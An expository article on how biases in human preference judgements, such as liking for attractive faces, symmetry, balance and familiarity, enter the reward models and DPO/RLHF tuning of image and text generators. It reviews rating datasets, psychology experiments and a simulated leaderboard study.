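# Biases in human preference judgements used to train generative models

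## How human comparisons become a training signal

Generative models are programs that produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. Developers first train a base model to imitate a very large collection of text or pictures, but its outputs often miss what the user wanted. They then tune the model in later stages, and much of this tuning uses choices made by raters, paid or volunteer, who look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick one. The two outputs and a label for the winner form a preference pair, and the larger public datasets hold several hundred thousand pairs.

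A preference bias is a systematic shift in ratings caused by a feature other than the quality the ratings are meant to measure. For example, raters can choose an answer because it is longer or has a bulleted list, or an image because it has a prettier face or a more familiar composition, even when the alternative is better on the quality being measured. A generator trained on these ratings can learn the bias and pass it on through its outputs to people who never rated anything.

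### From the screen to a score

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application that collects human comparisons of generated images. A user types a prompt, for instance "Portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear", and the application shows two images. The user clicks the better one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again, until the prompt changes. The application logs the prompt, both images and a label, but not the reason for the choice. The label assigns 1 to the preferred image and 0 to the other, or one half to each for a tie. The experiments used 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users.

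Text models are trained in much the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human choices. A team of about 40 contractors ranked several answers to each prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs: first beats second, first beats third, and so on. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor because of cost.

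A generator in training produces outputs that no rater has seen, so developers need something that extends the labels to new cases. That is the job of the reward model, a second model that gives any output a score, the reward, meant to predict which output raters would choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater picks A is

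$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. That probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has a feature that raters happen to like, and the feature is worth 0.4 reward units. The answer with the feature has a σ(0.4), or about 60%, chance of winning. An answer that is better by one unit would normally win 73% of its comparisons, but only 65% if the weaker answer has the feature.

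Fitting works in the opposite direction, inferring rewards from choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard rule, which adjusts the reward model to make $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ small for each pair, where $y_w$ is the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one. If raters pick the output with a given feature in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the best fit gives that feature a reward of ln(0.6/0.4), which is again about 0.4. The rule does not distinguish features that make an answer better from features that make it more likeable. It also assumes that everyone has the same reward function. If half the raters like a feature and the other half dislike it just as much, the fitted value is roughly zero, the same as if nobody cared.

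### From the score to a changed generator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes the generator towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here x is the prompt, y an output, π the generator in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before the preference tuning. For text, that copy is usually a base model already trained on some example answers. The first term favours outputs with high reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. Without this penalty, the generator could drift into outputs where the reward model is unreliable, or repeat one high-scoring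 answer (mode collapse).

The size of β decides how much a rater's small lean matters. The generator that solves the objective exactly gives each output the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take again two equally good answers, equally likely before tuning, one with the feature worth 0.4. With β at 1, the tuned generator produces them in a ratio of 60 to 40, just as raters chose them. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 55 to 1. This is the optimum on paper, and a real training run need not reach it.

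Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured the tuned models at about the same rate as those who had. This is reasonable evidence that training picked up more than the quirks of a few individuals, but not evidence against a bias that both groups share, since the contractors who supplied no data would reward that bias too.

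Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal generator so that the reward appears as β times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the generator itself:

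$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each training step makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the generator currently ranks the two in the wrong order. The labels and the assumption about what they mean are the same as in RLHF, so dropping the reward model does not remove any bias in the choices.

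These methods have to be adapted for image generators. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture appears, and they give no simple probability for a finished image. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) surveys the workarounds. One treats each denoising step as an action and gives the reward only at the end. Another passes the reward model's gradient back into the generator. Xu, Liu and colleagues took the second route in *ImageReward* after noticing that, in a run of 40 steps, their reward model could generally tell good images from bad ones after step 30. Their method stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image, scores it and corrects the generator. DPO also has an image version, Diffusion-DPO, which uses the chosen and rejected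 images to adjust the denoising at every step (*Alignment of Diffusion Models*, 2024). Methods like these can reuse people's earlier choices. For example, *FestDPO* (2026), a DPO method for generators that need only a few steps, uses a later release of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs.

### What raters are asked to judge

The formulas treat every label as the same kind of fact. The instructions behind the labels differ a good deal.

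Pick-a-Pic users are asked to choose only by personal taste. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes their instruction, "Click the image you personally prefer", in a comparison of image datasets. The users wrote the prompts themselves, so they also know what they had in mind.

The Human Preference Dataset (HPD) combines prompt match and image quality in a single ranking. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, seven of them to check the work of the rest, and told them to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". The guidance puts quality first when the two criteria conflict, and the prompt decides only when two images look about equally good. In one example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns. Raters should prefer a picture of a cat with elf ears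 where the horns should be to one that is blurred, with repeated parts and a broken structure.

ImageReward's rating procedure comes closest to a checklist. Raters score each image for fidelity and match with the prompt, flag harmful content, and then rank the set of four to nine images. Fidelity and harmlessness usually count for more than the match with the prompt, although a clearly better match can make up for a slight flaw. Mannering and colleagues judge that this dataset puts the least weight on personal preference and aesthetics, but its instructions still involve taste at several points. The top of the fidelity scale calls for "beautiful and coordinated pictures". For close cases, the guidance relies on personal preference: "Which generated images would you prefer to receive from AI painters?" One example of an unfaithful image shows a person eating noodles with their hands, a judgement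 that depends on table manners as much as on image errors.

Later projects tried to make these judgements more reliable. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) has raters score aesthetics, match with the prompt and detail separately, then give an overall verdict that includes their subjective preferences. The separate scores at least let a researcher see when an image does well on aesthetics but poorly on matching the prompt, or the reverse. *HPSv3* (2025) screens for agreement. Raters must agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Nine to 19 raters then judge each pair, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence go into training, apart from a portion taken from users of the image service Midjourney. This screening removes careless choices, but it also removes pairs on which people honestly differ, and it keeps any taste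 that nearly everyone shares.

### Three complaints under one name

The definition of a preference bias depends on what the rating should measure, and people who complain of bias use different standards.

One complaint is that a rater's choice departs from the stated criterion, as when the instructions specify fidelity and the rater rewards something else. Mannering and colleagues report a clear case in which participants told to rank face images by fidelity still tended to favour the faces they found attractive, even among real photographs, though less strongly than participants told to rank by aesthetic preference. This complaint is the easiest to test because the criterion is written down. It hardly applies to Pick-a-Pic, where the criterion is whatever the user likes.

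A second complaint is that a rater's choice differs from their own considered judgement. Someone clicks on the glossier picture, or the answer that looks more thorough, but would change their mind after a careful look. Ouyang and colleagues, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, point out that revealed preferences (what people pick) can differ from ideal preferences, and that both differ from instructions and values. A single click can't reveal such a change of mind, so testing for it requires a second, slower judgement from the same person. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged unreasonably fast, but acknowledge that some may still have chosen carelessly. In the face study, participants who took longer tended to show less bias towards attractive faces, but the trend among the 47 participants was not statistically significant and is weak evidence at most.

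The third complaint is that raters can follow the instructions perfectly, stand by every choice on reflection, and still have different tastes from the people who will use the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and that the contractors were mainly English speakers. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text affects a minority more than others. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), an audit of image reward models, treats the raters' cultural preferences as an inevitable part of what such models learn.

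Whether a common preference counts as a bias depends on which sense of the word is meant. Kirstain and colleagues observe that people typically prefer more vivid images. In the first sense, whether this is a bias depends on the instruction. Choosing the more vivid image is correct under Pick-a-Pic's instruction, but it is an error if the rater was asked to judge the match with the prompt and vividness decided the choice. In the second sense, it depends on whether the rater would make the same choice after a longer look, and in the third, on whether people outside the sample also prefer vivid images.

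There is a good case for leaving such tastes alone. The person who typed the prompt knows at least as well as any outsider what picture they wanted. When Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and coworkers to guess which image the original user had chosen, the guesses scored 68.0% on a measure that gives partial credit for ties, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. If users like vivid colour, a generator that supplies it is doing what they want. Calling this a bias requires a standard of image quality other than what people like, and it is hard to say what that standard would be. It is difficult even to tell error from taste. Wu and colleagues say that in most cases they cannot tell whether two raters differ because of noise or because they judge beauty differently.

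However, preference scores are also used as general measures of quality. Kirstain and colleagues trained their reward model, PickScore, on clicks that expressed personal preference, then recommended it for evaluating image generators in general. A developer who reads a high PickScore as a sign of better images is applying a different criterion from the one the raters used. Tuning also applies common tastes to users who asked for something else, which is difficult to call serving them. For example, Mannering and colleagues found that preference-tuned generation can override an explicit request for an unattractive face.

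Much of this dispute goes away once someone says what the score is for. A reward model that favours vivid images accurately predicts clicks on Pick-a-Pic, but is wrong in a known direction as a measure of fidelity. The third complaint is harder to resolve, because no wording of the instructions settles whose taste should count. One response is to fit rewards to individual users instead of averaging across them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded pairs, holding out 50 pairs from each for testing. This is possible because Pick-a-Pic keeps an anonymous identifier for every user, whereas HPD did not track which rater made which choice. The approach also needs a long history of clicks, which new users do not have.

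## Laboratory experiments on symmetry, balance and familiarity

Psychologists have run experiments on visual taste since the nineteenth century. Gustav Fechner concluded then that people most like rectangles whose sides are in the golden ratio, about 1.618 to 1, but *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* (Redies, Bartho and colleagues, 2025) reports that carefully controlled modern studies do not support him. Experiments give more support to preferences for symmetry, balance and familiarity, although each depends on the kind of picture and on how the experimenter asks.

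Most of these experiments use simple images such as dot patterns, polygons or a few circles on a white square, so researchers can change one feature, keep the rest the same and see whether liking changes. They can't isolate a feature this way in a log of clicks on generated images, because the two images in a pair usually differ in dozens of ways. However, the participants in the experiments were mostly university students, and they never saw a generated image or judged how well a picture matched a prompt.

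### Symmetry

Bertamini, Rampone and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry preference in shapes, faces, flowers and landscapes*, tested whether people like symmetry in every kind of picture. They collected greyscale images of male faces, female faces, angular shapes, smooth shapes, flowers and landscapes, ten of each, and made a version of each image with perfect left-right symmetry. For faces they blended the two sides, and for everything else they mirrored the left half. Forty-two students in Liverpool rated the images for beauty. Each student saw only one version of any image, so nobody could guess the purpose by comparing the two. The students rated how obvious the symmetry was only after they had finished rating beauty.

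The researchers expressed each rating in standard deviations from that student's own average. On this scale, symmetrical shapes scored about 0.28 higher than the originals, and symmetrical faces about 0.09 higher. These gaps are twice the published coefficients, which measure the distance from the midpoint between the two versions. The result for shapes is very unlikely to be chance, but the one for faces is only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). Mirroring did not reliably change the attractiveness ratings of flowers, and it lowered those of landscapes by about 0.17.

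The students noticed the symmetry in the landscapes and rated it as very obvious. Bertamini and colleagues think it looked artificial. Hills and trees almost never mirror each other, and symmetry in a landscape lies in how separate things are arranged, whereas in a face it belongs to a single object. Even so, among the mirrored landscapes, students rated the ones they found more symmetrical as more beautiful, which the researchers did not expect. For flowers, the researchers point to an earlier study by Hůla and Flegr, in which people preferred wildflowers with radial symmetry, like the petals of a daisy, and also found them the most typical. Mirroring a flower left to right does not add that kind of symmetry.

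A second, smaller study showed 25 people both versions, with some images in colour this time, and gave consistent results. Individuals' liking for symmetry in one kind of image was clearly linked to their liking for it in another only for shapes and flowers. A student who liked symmetry in faces, for example, was no more likely than anyone else to like it in flowers. A reward model that gave every symmetrical image the same bonus would therefore predict these people's preferences poorly. The subject of an image also mattered far more than its symmetry. The average landscape scored almost two standard deviations above the average angular shape, a difference about seven times the effect of symmetry on shapes.

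Rating images on a beauty scale makes people think about beauty, which raters working quickly through image pairs may hardly do. *The Pleasantness of Visual Symmetry* (Pecchinenda, Bertamini and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people respond to symmetry without deliberately judging it. The study used priming, in which a picture appears briefly and the participant then responds to something else. If the picture causes a pleasant feeling, the feeling should affect the response.

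In the first experiment, 20 people saw a symmetrical or random dot pattern for 150 milliseconds and then pressed a key to classify a word as positive or negative. Symmetrical patterns did not make people faster with positive words, but did make them slightly more accurate (98% against 95%). In the second, another 20 people also had to report whether the pattern had been symmetrical. They took 1,026 milliseconds to classify positive words after symmetrical patterns and 1,098 after random ones. This difference could come from a clash between answers rather than a feeling, because someone who has mentally grouped "random" with "negative" will hesitate over a positive word after a random pattern, whether or not the pattern was pleasant.

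The third experiment removed the clash by having 16 people read the words aloud. They took 471 milliseconds to begin saying a positive word that followed a symmetrical pattern and 477 milliseconds when it followed a random one. In the fourth experiment, 18 people who knew no Chinese judged whether Chinese characters looked pleasant. They said yes to 60% of the characters that followed a symmetrical pattern and 50% of those that followed a random one.

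Pecchinenda and colleagues conclude that people find symmetry pleasant even when they aren't attending to it. The results tend to support this, but they are fragile. The key test in the third experiment just misses significance (p = 0.053), and the fourth experiment barely reaches it (p = 0.047). The paper also gives p = 0.003 for the six-millisecond gap, but the reported test statistic (2.34, with 16 people) corresponds to about 0.03.

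### Art expertise

People who know more about art tend to prefer symmetry less strongly, at least when asked directly. Weichselbaum, Leder and Ansorge (2018), in *Implicit and Explicit Evaluation of Visual Symmetry*, tested 49 psychology students and 30 art history students in Vienna. The students took an art quiz scored out of 34, then rated the beauty of abstract black-and-white patterns from 1 to 7. Symmetrical patterns averaged 4.24 and asymmetrical ones 2.83. Ratings of asymmetrical patterns rose by about 0.04 points for each extra quiz point, while ratings of symmetrical ones stayed about the same. The fitted gap between the two shrinks from about 2 points at the lowest quiz score in the sample to about two-thirds of a point at the highest, so even the most expert students preferred symmetry.

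The same students took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people link two ideas. They sorted words into positive and negative and patterns into symmetrical and asymmetrical, using the same two keys for both tasks. They responded in 715 milliseconds on average when symmetrical patterns shared a key with positive words, and in 846 milliseconds when symmetrical patterns shared a key with negative words. The size of this difference was uncorrelated with the quiz score (r = 0.03).

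The researchers suggest that experts share the quick response to symmetry but use other criteria when they stop to judge. The experiment does not show whether art training causes this, because people who already enjoy asymmetry may be more likely to study art. *Cognitive basis for the development of aesthetic preference* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that found a stronger effect, in which long art training reversed the preference for symmetry. Raters selected for agreement with professional artists, as in HPSv3, may therefore value symmetry less than the general public does.

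### Balance

Balance concerns how visual weight is distributed in a picture. Rudolf Arnheim, a psychologist of art, compared it with mechanical balance. Each element has a weight that depends on its size, colour and shape, and elements further from the centre have more effect on the balance. A picture is balanced when the centre of this weight falls on the centre of the frame.

Symmetry is one way to achieve balance. A picture whose left half mirrors its right half is always balanced from side to side, though it can still be top-heavy. But a picture can also be balanced without any symmetry if a large element near the centre offsets a small one further out. The left-hand grid below is an example, with ■ for a black cell:

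```
. . ■ .        . . ■ .
. . ■ .        . . ■ .
. . ■ .        . . ■ .
■ . . .        . . . ■
```

Hübner and Fillinger (2016), in *Comparison of Objective Measures for Predicting Perceptual Balance and Visual Aesthetic Preference*, compared two ways of computing balance. The simpler one is the deviation of the centre of mass (DCM). It counts every black pixel as one unit of weight and every white pixel as zero, finds the average position of the black pixels, and measures how far this lies from the middle of the frame. With the width and height of the picture both set to 1,

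$$\mathrm{DCM} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{d_x^2 + d_y^2}}{0.5},$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the middle. A score of 0 means perfect balance.

The centres of the four columns in each grid lie at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The left-hand grid has three black cells in the third column and one in the first, so the average horizontal position is (3 × 0.625 + 0.125)/4 = 0.5. The average vertical position is also 0.5, because each row has one black cell. The DCM is therefore 0, although the picture has no symmetry. In the right-hand grid, the black cell from the first column has moved to the fourth. The average horizontal position becomes (3 × 0.625 + 0.875)/4 = 0.6875, which is 0.1875 from the middle, and the DCM rises to 37.5. The software from Redies and colleagues uses a different scale, on which a centre of mass in the corner scores 100, so the same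 grid would score about 26.5.

The other measure comes from the Assessment of Preference for Balance (APB), a test by Wilson and Chatterjee. It compares the amount of black in different parts of the picture. For the horizontal direction, divide the picture into four equal vertical strips containing $A_1$ to $A_4$ black pixels, N in total, and compute

$$h = 100 \cdot \frac{|(A_1 + A_2) - (A_3 + A_4)|}{N}, \qquad h_{io} = 100 \cdot \frac{|(A_1 + A_4) - (A_2 + A_3)|}{N}.$$

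The first number compares the left half with the right, and the second compares the outer strips with the inner ones. The same comparisons for the vertical direction and the two diagonals bring the total to eight numbers, and the APB score is their average. Low scores again mean good balance. Unlike DCM, the left-right comparison does not depend on how far an element is from the middle. In the left-hand grid, h is 50 because three of the four black cells are on the right, even though the centre of mass is exactly in the middle.

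Hübner and Fillinger tested both measures on pictures of seven black circles or hexagons of different sizes. Experiments 1 and 2 used Wilson and Chatterjee's pictures, and experiment 3 used new pictures with randomly placed elements. The table gives the correlations between the scores and people's ratings. The correlations are negative because a low score means better balance.

| Experiment | Rating | APB, average of all participants | DCM, average of all participants | APB, typical individual | DCM, typical individual |
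|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 16 people, 130 pictures | Balance | −0.78 | −0.82 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| 2: 21 people, same pictures | Liking | −0.87 | −0.84 | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| 3: 23 people, 144 new pictures | Balance | −0.84 | −0.92 | −0.55 | −0.63 |
| 3: same people and pictures | Liking | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.28 | −0.29 |

Balance seems to explain most of the group-average liking for these pictures, but it predicts individual liking less well. Averaging cancels out individual differences and leaves shared taste, so a measure can predict the average well and still predict one person's liking poorly. In experiment 2, individual correlations between APB and liking ranged from −0.86 to +0.39, which means that some people preferred the unbalanced pictures. The individual correlations are the better guide for preference pairs labelled by a single rater. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8%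 of the variation in one person's liking. The researchers also excluded four people from experiment 3 because their balance ratings ran opposite to everyone else's. They assumed that these people had misunderstood the task, which is plausible, but excluding them makes agreement look higher.

Participants may have liked how evenly the elements filled a picture rather than how balanced it was. When the centre of mass lies near an edge, the elements have to bunch together there, so the unbalanced pictures were also the least evenly filled. In experiment 2, a separate measure of evenness predicted average liking about as well as APB did (0.85). APB itself partly measures evenness, because it compares inner and outer areas. One picture with all its elements near the middle had a poor APB score of 47 but a nearly perfect DCM score of 2.7. Participants rated it as more balanced than most, in line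 with DCM. They also barely distinguished balance from symmetry. Their average ratings of the two correlated at 0.93, although a pixel-by-pixel measure found little mirror symmetry in any of the pictures.

Both measures, APB and DCM, do worse with more complex pictures. In *Perceptual Balance, Stability, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, Hübner and Fillinger (2019) had 52 people rate 42 abstract greyscale pictures, some with a single element and others with a great many marks that suggested movement. Neither measure correlated significantly with balance ratings or liking. Complexity, measured by how far a computer could compress the image file, correlated with liking at 0.81. People's own balance ratings still predicted liking in pictures with several elements, but not in those with only one. In a second experiment, people seemed to judge the balance of many of these pictures by whether the arrangement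 looked stable enough to stay upright. They also describe an analysis of about 700 architectural photographs on Instagram, in which the two measures explained only about 10% of the variation in the number of likes among photographs that showed a three-dimensional scene.

### Mere exposure

People tend to like things more if they have encountered them before, even if those encounters brought no reward. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. *Old Proverbs in New Skins* recounts that Robert Zajonc's classic 1968 work showed that more common words tend to have more positive associations. This is weak evidence on its own, because people may simply talk more about pleasant things. Experiments that control what people see provide better evidence. In one experiment from *Trait and state anxiety reduce the mere exposure effect*, 24 people studied made-up words and later preferred them to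 new ones 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The mere exposure effect extends to shapes, faces and people, and it occurs even when exposure is too brief to notice consciously, according to *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure*. According to *Headlines win elections*, about 10 showings reliably produce the effect, but for some kinds of material, liking falls again after 30 or more. A common explanation is that people first learn that the thing is harmless and then get bored with it. Simple pictures may become boring sooner because there is less to learn.

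*The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* cites a meta-analysis in which the mere exposure effect was somewhat smaller for paintings and line drawings. However, many of the studies with paintings left no delay between the first and second viewing, which may have affected the result. An experiment with painted portraits in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found no mere exposure effect among 24 people, who liked easily recognised portraits more than challenging ones at both viewings.

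The effect of repeated viewing also depends on whether people judge the pictures each time. Mere exposure experiments usually show the pictures first and ask for judgements later. When people judge the same pictures repeatedly, their ratings tend to fall, a pattern that *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* describes as aesthetic fatigue. Raters of generated images judge one pair after another, so their task is closer to the fatigue experiments. They rarely see the same image many times, but seeing many images in a similar style could also lower their ratings.

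### Typical examples and easy processing

A picture can also feel familiar to people who have never seen it, because it resembles others of its kind. Psychologists call the most typical example of a category its prototype. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* summarises a 2006 experiment by Winkielman and colleagues that used patterns of dots and shapes. After a short training phase, participants found new patterns more attractive the closer the patterns were to the prototype, which the participants had never seen. The paper also reports no such effect with greebles, artificial objects that researchers use because nobody has prior experience of them. People did not find blends of several greebles more attractive than ordinary greebles, whether or not they had trained on them.

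Typicality may also explain some of the results on symmetry. The wildflowers that people liked best were typical as well as symmetrical, while mirrored landscapes are atypical. Hübner and Fillinger note that typicality also strongly affected how much people liked Japanese calligraphy. Typicality bias, the finding that people prefer conventional text, is based on different evidence.

In 2004 Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman proposed processing fluency as a single explanation for the appeal of symmetry, typicality and repeated exposure. All three make a picture easier to take in. Half of a symmetrical pattern is enough to predict the other half, and a typical or familiar object is quicker to recognise. This ease produces a mild pleasant feeling, which people attribute to the picture. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* describes the original experiments, which varied only the ease of processing.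 Researchers made simple pictures easier to see by showing a related image beforehand, raising the contrast or leaving them on screen for longer, and people liked the easier versions more. Other studies found more activity in the muscles used for smiling when people viewed easier pictures.

The theory predicts that people who process symmetry more easily should like it more. Weichselbaum and colleagues found that students recognised symmetrical patterns about 60 milliseconds faster on average, but those with a larger speed advantage did not have a stronger implicit preference for symmetry (r = −0.03). An earlier study cited by Pecchinenda and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the theory. In that study, the smiling muscles of people told to look for random patterns responded more to those patterns than to symmetrical ones, perhaps because people enjoy finding what they are looking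 for.

Huang and colleagues tested more directly how familiarity and ease work together, in a study of four-year-olds in China. Children of this age pay more attention to symmetrical patterns but do not yet call them more beautiful. In the main experiment, 64 children played a game matching stickers to a chart, half with only symmetrical line drawings and half with only asymmetrical ones. They then saw pairs of drawings that differed only in symmetry and pointed to the one they found more beautiful or liked better. Children who had played with symmetrical drawings chose the symmetrical one 77% of the time. Those who had played with asymmetrical drawings chose the asymmetrical one 47% of the time, no better than chance, although they recognised the drawings from the game. Another 32 children who had not played the game chose the symmetrical one 52.5% of the time, also close to chance.

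When the researchers repeated the experiment with drawings the children had never seen, those who had played with symmetrical drawings still chose symmetry 73% of the time. Exposure had therefore made them like symmetrical drawings in general, not only the ones in the game. Exposure had this effect only for the type of drawing that children already found easier to perceive, so neither familiarity nor ease of processing was enough alone. The study inferred ease of processing from how well the children remembered the drawings, rather than measuring it directly.

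People often do not like the plainest pictures best, so ease of processing cannot fully explain their preferences. Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking rises with complexity up to a point and then falls. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings* calls the support for this mixed, partly because the theory cannot predict where the peak lies. In Hübner and Fillinger's 2019 study of abstract pictures, liking rose with complexity across the whole range. A later theory, the pleasure-interest model, holds that people enjoy easy processing but can also enjoy making sense of a difficult picture. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* reports evidence for this model from people looking at art. On this view, how much time and attention raters give to a picture could change which one they prefer.

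### Applying the results to generated images

*Three minutes to change preferences* points out that most fluency experiments measure liking while the picture is still in view, so the effects may not last long enough to change behaviour in daily life. This common doubt matters little for raters, because they also choose with the images in front of them, and their labels remain in the data even if the feeling fades.

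These experiments may not show how much symmetry affects choices between generated images. The two versions of a picture in the symmetry experiments were otherwise almost identical, whereas two images generated from the same prompt can differ in their colours, level of detail, the pose of a figure or the number of fingers on a hand. Any of these differences could outweigh a slight preference for symmetry. Ratings of single pictures also don't translate directly into win rates, so a gap of 0.28 standard deviations between shapes rated one at a time does not show how often people would choose the symmetrical one in a direct comparison. The children in Huang and colleagues' study did make direct comparisons, but between simple drawings that differed only in symmetry.

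Raters of generated images can also judge how well an image matches its prompt, a criterion that the laboratory experiments did not have. Users probably expect symmetry in the front of a cathedral but not in a forest path. Raters who prefer a symmetrical cathedral may therefore just be choosing the image that better matches the prompt. To test whether they prefer symmetry itself, an experimenter would need to vary symmetry separately from the match with the prompt.

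Familiarity is even harder to isolate, because nobody knows which pictures a rater has seen over a lifetime. If raters prefer conventionally composed portraits, it might be because they have seen many similar ones, because such portraits are easy to take in, or because these portraits contain fewer errors, since generators have more examples of them to learn from. Only the last would be the kind of quality difference that ratings are usually meant to capture, and researchers cannot distinguish it from the other two using the choices alone.

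A direct test would show raters two versions of the same generated image, with the same prompt, that differ only in symmetry or balance. None of these laboratory studies did this, so any claim that raters favour symmetrical or balanced generated images is an inference from results with simpler pictures.

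## Experiments that vary one feature of what raters judge

Researchers can also run experiments that change one feature at a time in the outputs that raters judge. This helps them avoid attributing a preference to the wrong feature, which is easy to do with a log of preference pairs because features tend to occur together.

Suppose raters compare images of faces and care only about image errors. A newer generator makes fewer errors than an older one, so its images win 80% of the comparisons between the two. It also supplies the more attractive face in 75% of the pairs. The more attractive face then wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time, although raters ignore attractiveness. If an experimenter arranges for each generator to supply the more attractive face in half of the pairs, that face wins 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of the time, as it should when attractiveness has no effect on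 raters' choices.

An analyst can adjust for anything a log records, such as which generator made each image. An experiment can also account for differences that nobody recorded, provided it changes only one feature. This is difficult in practice because software that makes a face more attractive may also smooth the skin, and a language model told to sound unsure may also write less.

### Attractive faces

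Mannering and colleagues tested whether people rank attractive faces above equally good images of less attractive ones. They recruited 51 people through the online platform Prolific and excluded four who withdrew consent or did not finish the survey, leaving 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. One group ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

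The main test used only the two real photographs in each set. Neither has generation errors, so someone who ranks by fidelity should have little reason to put the more attractive person first. For each set, the researchers took the participant's own attractiveness ratings and subtracted the rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged these differences for each participant. The averages were reliably above zero under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference), whereas they would scatter around zero if attractiveness were unrelated to rank.

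The difference was smaller under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028). That result is less secure because the test was one-sided and counted only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants also tended to rank faces higher when they found them more trustworthy, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity had no significant effect. Few studies have checked this directly in ratings of this kind, but a single rating of how familiar a face seems is a poor substitute for controlling what people have seen before.

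The study had only 47 participants, so it is better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is. Its evidence on attractiveness is also correlational, because the researchers varied the instruction but not the attractiveness of any face. They compared photographs of different people, and a flattering portrait may also have better lighting or a better pose. None of the real photographs was labelled "blurry" in the dataset, but that rules out only the most obvious difference in quality. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge.

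Even if the bias is real, participants may have been following the fidelity instruction. Mannering and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Makowski and colleagues, who briefly showed people real faces and asked them which were AI-generated. People were more likely to think the attractive faces were real. If attractive faces look more real, someone who ranks them higher for fidelity is following the instruction but making a perceptual error. A reward model would learn the same bias either way, but rewording the instruction would do less to remove it if the cause is perceptual.

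### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards rank image generators by how often users prefer their images. Many use Elo ratings, a system from chess that is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. A generator that leads by d points should win this share of its comparisons:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a contest between real photographs and generated faces. From each set they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, by the participant's own ratings. The average attractiveness was 34.1 for the photographs and 67.9 for the generated faces. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^−0.31), or about 67%. The lead was 117 points among participants who ranked by fidelity and 131 among those who ranked by aesthetic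 preference.

They then reversed the selection, making the photographs more attractive than the generated faces (63.5 against 53.7). The photographs led by about 12 points, with a win rate of 52%. Both contests compared real images with generated ones, so the source of the images alone can't explain the change. The second lead may be smaller because the gap in attractiveness was only about 10 points, compared with 34 in the first contest. Under the fidelity instruction, the generated faces led instead, by about 3 points.

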